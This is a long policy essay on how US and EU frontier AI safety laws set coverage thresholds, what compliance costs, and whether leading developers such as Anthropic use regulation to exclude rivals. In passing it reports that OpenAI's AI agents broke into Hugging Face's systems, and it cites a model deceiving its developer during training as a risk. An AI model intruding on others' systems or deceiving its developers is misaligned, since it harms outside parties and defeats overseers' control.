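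The middle tier may be empty. Microsoft and Amazon are rich enough to go straight to the top tier once they train a model above 10²⁶ operations. Mistral would need such a model before the bill covered it at all. The bill could also apply to Chinese developers that do business in the United States, but DeepSeek is hard to place because it doesn't publish its accounts. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These estimates support his description.

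### What each measure misses

A threshold based on training computation misses small but capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models like this also do better when they compute for longer before answering, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

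The amount of training computation is also hard to define. It is unclear whether developers should count a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computation used to generate training data with another model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may answer these questions differently, and that developers may choose whichever answer keeps a model just below the threshold.

Training also becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later. A developer could then build it without being covered by any of the American laws. The July FRONTIER text would make this worse, because officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as dangerous. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney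 general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but the final law left that out.

Revenue thresholds miss well-funded start-ups with little or nothing to sell. A start-up could raise $5 billion, spend $4 billion of it and train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but have no customers. It would be in the lowest tier in California and under the July FRONTIER text, whose higher tiers require both revenue and spending. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because only releasing a model triggers that duty.

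A growing company's revenue can also lag behind its importance. If Anthropic's annualised revenue grew at a steady rate from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, the company would have taken about a year to bring in the $5 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. By then its annualised revenue would have been around $14 billion.

A threshold based on AI spending would cover a start-up with no sales, but spending is difficult to verify. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, so a company that spent $12 billion on computing might report $9 billion as development and stay out of the top tier. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle that, since courts already have ways of treating related companies as one, and evasion would be conspicuous among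 so few developers. I expect separating training from serving customers to cause more trouble, because a developer could choose a favourable figure without hiding anything.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. They argue that a high enough threshold would spare smaller companies, reduce the pressure regulation puts on the industry to concentrate, and let officials focus on the developers that matter most.

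Some supporters of regulating AI developers as a whole compare them to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. A widely used AI system also needs continuous monitoring, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. By contrast, it makes sense to regulate each drug individually, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships.

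Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows a lot. A law that examined each model separately could miss the danger of using them together.

Regulating companies also avoids the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject covering a developer once its model proves dangerous, because that would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities.

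Their case is stronger for deciding what a law should require of covered companies than for deciding which companies to cover, since a spending test misses a cheap but dangerous model just as a revenue test does. The July FRONTIER text is a hybrid in which training computation determines whether a developer is covered, and revenue and spending determine how heavy its duties are. In the top tier, an IVO assesses the developer's governance as well as its models. Coverage is still unsettled even for the state laws now in force. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the choices California has to make in carrying out SB 53.

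### Whether exemptions favour challengers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that well-designed safety laws help challengers. In an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, he wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and Anthropic's support for testing frontier models more strictly than models behind the frontier.

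Amodei overstates SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. The law does not "completely exempt" every company with revenue below $500 million, because one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has to file reports. But it does not cover the great majority of AI start-ups, which train nothing near that size.

The challengers best placed to catch the leaders aren't exempt. Meta earns far less from AI than Anthropic does, but it faces the same duties because the revenue test counts its advertising. A new company competing at the frontier would have to spend billions and would probably cross the thresholds before it caught up, so the exemption would lower its costs only in the early stages.

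Stricter tests at the frontier could help challengers more. If the leaders had to wait three months for tests that other developers could skip, a company six months behind could close half the gap. Once it caught up, though, it would face the same tests, so the rule would do little to help it pull ahead.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a related advantage for new companies. In its model, an incumbent has to meet a stricter safety standard than a new company because an unsafe product would damage the incumbent's reputation more. Meeting the standard lowers the performance of the incumbent's product, so the new company can compete with much less training data. In the simplest case, the new company needs only a finite amount of data even though the incumbent has unlimited data.

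A law that applied only to incumbents could have the same effect, but only if its requirements made their models perform worse. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but doesn't make the model worse, so laws like SB 53 would probably give entrants little of this advantage. A law that made incumbents remove or restrict dangerous abilities might give entrants more. Entrants would then gain customers partly because their models were less safe.

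Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens. Frazier doesn't give their reasons, but a law could affect a company it exempts in several ways.

A large customer may ask every AI supplier for documents that the law requires only from some. For example, a bank used to receiving audit reports from OpenAI might send the same questionnaire to a start-up with twenty employees, which might lose the contract if it declined to answer. Start-ups also buy from the covered developers, which may raise prices to cover the cost of complying or require more checks on who is using a model and for what. Measuring how often these things happen would show much more about the burden on start-ups than reading the text of an exemption.

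A company that grows past a size threshold takes on new duties all at once. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company that became a large developer after the law was in place would have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. American banks limited their growth to stay below such thresholds, but an AI company whose sales were doubling every few months would be foolish to turn away customers to avoid an audit. Staying below the 10²⁶ compute threshold is more tempting, because a developer can choose the size of its next training run and might accept a slightly weaker model to remain exempt.

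### Duties on open-weight models

Many small companies build on open-weight models, so duties on the original developers can affect them too. The July FRONTIER text lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. In that case, a developer that already sold access to a model would have to publish a new transparency report before letting people download it. If this made developers less willing to release the weights of their best models, exempt start-ups would lose free access to those models.

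A start-up might become covered by modifying someone else's model. Suppose an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a start-up uses 10²² more, less than a hundredth of a percent, to adapt it for legal work. The FRONTIER text adds the computation used for modifications to that of the original training run, so the adapted model is above the threshold. It is unclear whether the start-up would count as having trained the model. It could reasonably argue that it hadn't, but it might have to pay a lawyer to find out. Adding a sentence that limits coverage to developers who did most of the computation themselves would solve the problem.

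By contrast, the EU's AI Act places only light transparency duties on companies that retrain a frontier model for further uses, according to CSIS.

### The price of an exemption

A developer exempt from a safety law may build a dangerous model without taking the precautions the law requires of others. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this risk as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might become at least as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that the public would have a false sense of security.

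The effect of an exemption on safety depends on how dangerous the exempt models are. As an invented example, suppose each of six developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a mandate halves the risk for those it covers. If it covers all six, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.12 a year to 0.06. If it exempts one, the number is 0.07. But if the exemption also attracts three more uncovered developers, the number rises to 0.13, which is more than the 0.12 expected without the law. If the four exempt developers' models are only a quarter as dangerous, the number is 0.07.

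The case for exemptions therefore depends on weaker models being much less dangerous. That is plausible for risks that appear only in the most capable systems, such as a model deceiving its developer during training. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because a model capable enough to help build one is dangerous even if better models exist. The best open-weight models are only about six months behind the most capable models, so an ability that worries regulators today could soon be available from a developer they don't supervise.

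An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered cheaper models if they cost at least $5 million and were made by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. CSIS notes that developers could have avoided this rule by making a small model powerful in some other way. New York removed the rule from the final law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal leaves this gap and that they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack, because that would help no matter who built the model used in the attack.

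Emergency powers could cover part of the gap with little burden on small developers, who would have no obligations unless their model posed an immediate danger. The July FRONTIER text includes such a power, and it applies to frontier developers of any revenue. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could use it only against a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could not use it against a smaller model, even with good evidence that the model was about to cause a catastrophe.

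## What safety mandates cost beside the cost of building frontier AI

A safety mandate's cost can drive out frontier developers only if it is large relative to what they already spend. Most duties in today's laws probably cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, while a leading developer spends billions on computing power. Delaying a model's release can cost a company far more than the paperwork, because the company loses sales or uses up its cash while it waits.

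### The cost of each duty

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a policy group that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months to test a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. It based the cost of outside tests on expert interviews and on costs in other regulated industries, such as car making. It took the cost of documentation and quality management from the European Commission's assessment.

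| Training operations | Internal testing | Outside testing | Documents and quality management | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in computation raises the total compliance cost by only about 70 percent, from €0.8 million to €1.4 million, so most of the cost is close to fixed. Compliance looks small as a percentage of investment partly because the investment includes buying the chips. For OpenAI's GPT-4, The Future Society compared about €1 million in compliance costs with €457 million in investment. The same €1 million is roughly 1 percent of the $100 million that Goldstein and Salib give as GPT-4's training cost.

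Reporting to a government is mostly a fixed cost too, though estimates of it vary widely. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a crypto payments company put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. Rinehart asked three AI models for estimates and got 280 to 1,140 hours, which is weak evidence of what companies would spend. Official estimates are also unreliable. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, described one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million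 hours.

Companies do some of this work without a law requiring it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies, including comparatively small ones such as Magic and Cohere. For these twelve companies, a legal duty to publish a framework adds only the cost of meeting the law's particular requirements.

Testing costs rise with the number of models a developer releases, and the cost of some proposed duties would also rise with the size of each model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that anyone releasing a frontier model also publish a small version for outside researchers to study. They estimated that a version with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, would cost $92,759, or about 0.1 percent of a frontier training budget. Their proposal requires the small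 version to have at least 0.5 percent of the original's parameters, so a model with 2 trillion would need a version with at least 10 billion, which would still be cheap.

Outside audits can examine much more than outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to assess a company's practices as well as its systems, with deep access to information that isn't public. Such an audit would presumably cost more than the tests The Future Society priced, but how much more depends on what the auditor examines. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the only outside investigation involved three researchers working for six days on seven agreed questions (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Any developer could afford an investigation of that size. Continuous auditing is a bigger commitment. *How frontier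 AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that it requires monitoring systems, engineers to maintain them and specialist skills, most of which a small developer would need as much as a large one.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three. More data and computing power helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to the model's inner workings was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another. The experiments included no prices and most of the audited models were tiny, but the results suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal its model's inner workings could sometimes pay for more testing instead, which would be easier for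 a rich company.

Security is the hardest cost to estimate, and The Future Society's estimate leaves it out. Any large company already defends against ordinary criminals, but protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service might require separate buildings, vetted staff and slower research. Some of that cost is fixed, and some grows with the number of chips and employees. If security added even 1 percent to a hypothetical $10 billion computing budget, it would cost $100 million, probably more than all the other duties except delay.

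Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *new era of compliance in the eu*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A 1 percent yearly chance of paying that would mean an expected cost of $20 million a year. For small companies the AI Act sets the maximum at €15 million even if that is more than 3 percent of turnover, so for a start-up with little revenue the maximum fine is closer to a fixed cost than to one that grows with revenue.

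### Two European figures that don't apply

Critics of AI regulation often quote two much larger figures, 17 percent of the cost of an AI system and €400,000 per company. Both are for high-risk applications, such as software that grades students or decides university admissions, rather than for frontier models.

The figures are based on a study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners. The Center for Data Innovation used it to predict that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applies in full only to high-risk systems whose makers don't already meet any of the requirements. CEPS had assumed that about a tenth of AI systems would count as high-risk. CEPS guessed that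 the Center had reached €400,000 by adding the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a yearly maintenance cost of €71,400. A Commission official also called the costs "largely overstated," according to Tech Monitor.

CEPS was defending its own work, and it conceded that the true costs could be higher or lower than its estimates, but it was right about what the figures measured. Papers have continued to misuse them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both figures, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives 17 percent as an upper estimate for AI systems without mentioning the high-risk category. Seventeen percent of a $10 billion frontier programme would be $1.7 billion, about a thousand times The Future Society's estimate for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

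### Compliance as a share of a training budget

Training budgets have grown so fast that any estimate of safety costs as a percentage of them soon goes out of date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives training costs of $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, though others report $100 million for GPT-4. It also quotes Amodei's forecast that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost about $1 billion and the next generation about $10 billion.

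A single training run is only part of what a developer spends. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion after the October filing.

Suppose a mandate costs $20 million a year, which is probably more than today's duties require if security and delay are left out. At The Future Society's prices, testing four of the largest models in a year would cost about €4 million, leaving most of the $20 million for audits and reports. Over three years the mandate would cost $60 million, which is 6 percent of a $1 billion programme and 0.6 percent of a $10 billion one.

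A mandate costing $20 million a year would hardly matter to a leading AI developer, even one with thin margins. Anthropic's projected operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 was only about 5 percent of sales, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. A cost equal to 6 percent of sales would have wiped out that profit, but $20 million is about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's yearly sales. By the third quarter, its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, so about one day's adjusted operating profit would have covered the mandate's yearly cost.

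For an entrant with a $1 billion programme, the extra 6 percent changes investors' decision only if the project was barely worth funding. Suppose many such entrants are seeking funding, and their expected payoffs are spread evenly between zero and $2 billion. Without the mandate, investors fund every company with an expected payoff above $1 billion. The mandate raises that threshold to $1.06 billion, so they turn down 6 percent of the companies they would otherwise have funded. The share would be higher if most entrants were close to breaking even, as the free-entry model assumes of the last firm to enter a market.

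Training costs are changing much faster. In a 2024 draft of *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek report that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by an average factor of 3.1 a year for 15 years. At that rate, the cost rises 6 percent every 19 days. So an entrant that can't afford the mandate probably can't afford to stay at the frontier.

The start-ups most at risk are those that train models large enough for a law to cover but spend far less than the leaders. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American laws, cost about $140 million. A company with a budget of $300 million could therefore cross the threshold, and $60 million would be a fifth of its budget. The state laws exempt it from the heavier duties while its revenue is below $500 million, but a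 future law without a revenue test might not.

The EU's heavier duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue and begin at 10²⁵ training operations, or about $14 million of computing at the same price. The Future Society estimates compliance for a model of that size at just under €1 million, which would add about 8 percent to the cost of the training run. Compliance would be a much smaller share of the developer's whole budget, which also covers staff and failed experiments.

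### What a three-month wait costs

The Future Society assumed that testing a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take more than five months. It counted the testers' salaries for that period but not the cost of delaying the model's release. If testing did delay the release, the delay would be by far the largest cost.

If a new model would raise a leading AI company's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion by 10 percent, delaying its release by three months would cost the company about $1.7 billion in sales. That is 84 times the $20 million it might spend on compliance in a year. But the company could keep selling its older models, and one with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand could easily survive the delay.

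Suppose an entrant has no product, has $600 million from investors, and spends $50 million a month on staff and rented chips. The three-month wait costs it $150 million, which is less than a tenth of the leader's lost sales but a quarter of the entrant's money. If the law guarantees a decision within three months, the entrant can try to raise the extra $150 million in advance. An open-ended review is much worse, because neither the company nor its investors can tell how much money would be enough.

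Waiting also shortens the time in which a model is worth paying for. If open-weight developers match the frontier after six months and don't have to wait for review, a three-month review halves the leader's head start over free alternatives. For an entrant two months behind the leader, the review would cut the head start from four months to one. The loss is smaller if open-weight developers need to see the new model before they can start catching up, because the review then delays them too.

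On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45 percent between the second and third quarters. The order was an export control, but a safety regulator's order to withdraw a model would interrupt sales in the same way, and would leave a start-up that had only one model with nothing to sell.

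### How concentrated the frontier would be anyway

Even without safety mandates, the frontier might have room for only a few developers. Vipra and Korinek argue that it tends towards concentration because training is expensive and answering another question is cheap, so the largest developer can spread its training costs over the most customers. One model can also serve many industries, which makes it hard for a specialist with a smaller market to keep up. They expected training costs to keep rising and thought a trillion-dollar model was conceivable by the end of the decade. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, however, and saw less need for antitrust action there.

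Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. They argue that this depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to the market. Competitors can afford to train a $1 billion model if it helps bring in more than $10 billion a year. They also doubt that having more users gives the leader a lasting advantage. Progress now depends less on collecting text from people and more on building virtual environments where models practise hard tasks, which newcomers can also build.

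Their comparison with railways is the most useful part of the argument. A second railway between two cities wastes money because the first could carry everyone. But they say the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If the cost of laying track fell that fast, a competitor could soon build its own line cheaply and undercut the first. The money wasted by building twice would fall at the same rate.

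This argument works better for the market as a whole than for the frontier. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training new models, so its fixed cost is that of an entire research programme. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, and attribute this mostly to investment in growth. Anthropic's move into profit in 2026 fits that explanation. But few companies can fund the years of losses that may come before a profit.

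Events since 2024 have partly supported both sides. In 2024, Vipra and Korinek considered OpenAI and Google far ahead of everyone else, and Anthropic's best model scored below those of Mistral and Inflection on a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving. Two years later Anthropic led the market in revenue, which shows that high fixed costs didn't protect the existing leaders, although the group of companies at the frontier is still small.

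### How quickly followers catch up

The cost of matching an existing model falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model at a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or by roughly half every six months. At the growth rate Vipra and Korinek report, frontier training costs rise by about 75 percent in six months. A company that matches the leaders' models six months later would therefore need to spend a little under 30 percent of what the leaders are spending by then. If the leaders are spending $10 billion, that is nearly $3 billion, which is still more than most start-ups could afford.

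Some followers appear to do far better than this. Goldstein and Salib point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in late 2024 reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had come out less than two years earlier and cost over $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure also excludes research costs, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method without repeating the research.

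Followers can also save money through distillation. In the price list from Upadhyay and colleagues, distilling a frontier model into a small one costs $12,290, compared with $70,053 for training the small model from scratch beforehand. The distillation price is for a frontier developer with full access to its own model. A competitor would have to buy or otherwise obtain the stronger model's outputs, and the frontier developer could try to stop it. Distillation is a good way for followers to catch up, but a poor way to overtake the leader because it depends on someone else having built the better model.

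How far followers trail the leading AI developers depends on the test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The gap is wider on harder tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026. On a simulated attack against a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test with 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so about twenty times on average.

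These followers limit what the leaders can charge, at least for tasks that the cheaper models do well. Customers who need the best model still have only a few companies to choose from.

### Which mandates could change the number of developers

Requiring companies to publish a safety framework, report incidents, test models and pay for a yearly audit would be very unlikely to change the number of companies at the frontier, because a company that can raise $10 billion to compete there can raise another $60 million to comply. These requirements could reduce the number of companies behind the frontier, but only if a law imposed all of them on companies with budgets of a few hundred million dollars or less.

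Requiring approval before release could change how many companies compete at the frontier, and the direction would depend on the details. If every developer has to wait and the regulator has no deadline, entrants will run out of money first. If only the most advanced models have to wait, companies with less advanced models can catch up. A review as long as the 27 months that drugs needed after 1967 would make a model obsolete before it went on sale. The MONITOR Act's licensing is therefore a much more plausible threat to entry than the reports and audits in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Strict security rules could also keep entrants out, but it is hard to say how many without a good estimate of what the rules would cost.

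Some duties could remove competitors almost regardless of compliance costs, because open-weight developers can't comply with them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a law required developers to withdraw dangerous models from use or keep their weights secret, they might stop releasing advanced open models wherever regulators enforced it. The number of frontier developers would stay the same, but they would face much less competition from cheap alternatives.

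## How leading AI companies try to shape the rules

Companies usually help write the safety mandates that will bind them, because they know more about AI than legislators do. Capture theory explains how that influence can turn a rule meant to serve the public into one that serves the companies. Suppose a rule would bring four companies $250 million each and cost 100 million customers $10 each. Each company's gain would pay for many lobbyists, but hardly any customer would spend an afternoon fighting over $10.

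An R Street Institute essay on AI recounts how the economist George Stigler showed that small, organised groups win favourable laws by lobbying. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that these groups often share a cause with people who want the same law for moral reasons. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on principle, while bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed. The two groups did not have to deceive each other or even talk to benefit from the same law.

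In R Street's version, people worried about AI risk are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The developers have a motive, since the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. They also have a head start in lobbying, because they have already paid to organise themselves politically, while people who haven't yet founded a rival company have nobody in Washington representing them.

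The theory can explain almost any position a company takes. Support for a safety law can be read as a wish to burden rivals, and opposition as a wish to escape duties. Support alone isn't good evidence that a company wants to keep competitors out, because sincere and cynical companies would both support a law that made AI safer and hurt competitors. It would be stronger evidence if a leading company backed a rule that cost its rivals more than itself, relative to what each could afford, and resisted changes that would ease the burden on those rivals without making AI much less safe.

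### The accusation and Amodei's reply

Anthropic attracts most of the accusations of regulatory capture because it has campaigned for safety laws more openly than its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The venture investor Marc Andreessen had made the charge more generally in 2023, when he used the term "bootleggers" for chief executives who stood to profit from a government-protected cartel. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios predicted more such accusations in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

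The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generics can't afford. It first objects that Amodei's proposals would restrict open-source models. This is the most plausible part of the accusation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, and open-weight developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

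Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Anthropic from the opposite side, in favor of tougher government enforcement. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that he supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that every developer run the tests and audits Anthropic already runs. If Anthropic already spends $20 million a year on this work, the law would cost it nothing extra and cost each rival up to $20 million a year. That is an advantage, but a cost of that size would matter only to developers far smaller than Google or OpenAI.

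Amodei answered the general charge in the exchange with Gavin Baker, calling it a "false choice" to say that AI must either be regulated and controlled by a few companies and politicians or be unregulated and widely spread. He argued that fair institutions can also spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also thinks AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the most capable models need so much computing power. In his view, open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

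That reply is a good answer to the claim that regulation always concentrates power, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's proposals would. Anthropic's record is more useful for judging that than its chief executive's account of its motives.

### What the companies have supported and opposed

The table lists Anthropic's main positions. The last column is a judgement based on the costs and coverage of each proposal.

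| Law or proposal | Anthropic's position | Likely effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Ambivalent, and wanted a higher coverage threshold | A higher threshold would have exempted more small developers |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Supported | Small, because the heavier duties have revenue tests |
| June 2026 proposal | Its own: outside testing, power to block models, strict security | Possibly large, through delay, security costs and limits on open weights |
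| October 2026 draft bill | Its own: weaker audits, blocking only by court order | Small, unless the security rules are expensive |
| November 2026 principles | Its own: includes slowing the most advanced models | Depends on whether followers must slow down too |

Anthropic's objection to SB 1047's threshold is evidence against the accusation, because a company trying to burden small rivals would have welcomed a low threshold. Its support for SB 53 is weaker evidence either way, since complying with that law costs every company so little. But exemptions for small companies don't help Meta or SpaceX, so a company that feared those two more than any start-up could support generous exemptions and still hope the rules would hurt its main competitors.

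The conduct of the other leading companies is harder to reconcile with a general plan to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills. If they had expected it to protect them from challengers, they would have had a reason to support it.

Much of the political money has also gone towards lighter rules. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some of Silicon Valley's largest investors back Leading the Future, a group that wants to block state AI laws in favour of a federal framework. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and its backers include Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other donors, who are concerned about safety, fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to another group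 that favours AI safeguards.

Lobbying for weak rules is also regulatory capture if it benefits the companies at the public's expense, but it makes entry easier for competitors instead of protecting incumbents from them. Weak rules save every developer money and leave other people exposed to the risks developers create. Someone who worries only about barriers to entry might overlook this kind of capture, or even welcome it as good for start-ups.

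### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Critics called it too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a bill that would require outside evaluations but set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. In June, Amodei had wanted the government either to do the evaluations itself or to authorise and inspect the private bodies that did them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

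Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and give the Commerce Department no power to tighten the standards later.

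Anthropic's draft bill fits poorly with the usual accusation that leading AI companies seek rules that shut out competitors. If audits are cheap, new entrants can afford them too. The requirement for a court order might even protect a challenger from an incumbent that had gained influence over the regulator, though a start-up would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for the court case. The most likely barrier to entrants is the draft's security provisions, which Hashim praises but which could be expensive.

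The draft is better evidence of lobbying for lax rules, but Anthropic may have had another motive. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the executive branch had repeatedly targeted it, and quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. This is believable, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models only four months earlier. But that motive doesn't make the draft any safer, because a rule that makes it hard to block a model out of political spite makes it equally hard to block a dangerous one.

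Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a much more demanding law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators at the companies, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced models. Anthropic's position has changed so much within a few months that neither the draft nor the essay alone reliably shows what it will support when Congress votes.

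### Standards that leading companies write

Companies can also exclude rivals without a new law, by agreeing on a technical standard. A standard for testing AI models might require particular tools that the companies that wrote it already own, or access to a model's inner workings, which a company building on someone else's model doesn't have. The standard may start out voluntary, but it becomes hard to avoid once insurers, large customers or regulators adopt it. This is one of the ways of raising rivals' costs that Salop and Scheffman describe, since the companies that wrote the standard may already meet it.

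The best-known American example is a dispute over the pipes that protect electrical wires inside buildings. Steel companies made these pipes, and in 1980 a maker of plastic pipes asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic ones in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. The steel companies argued that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes, and they recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's antitrust verdict stand.

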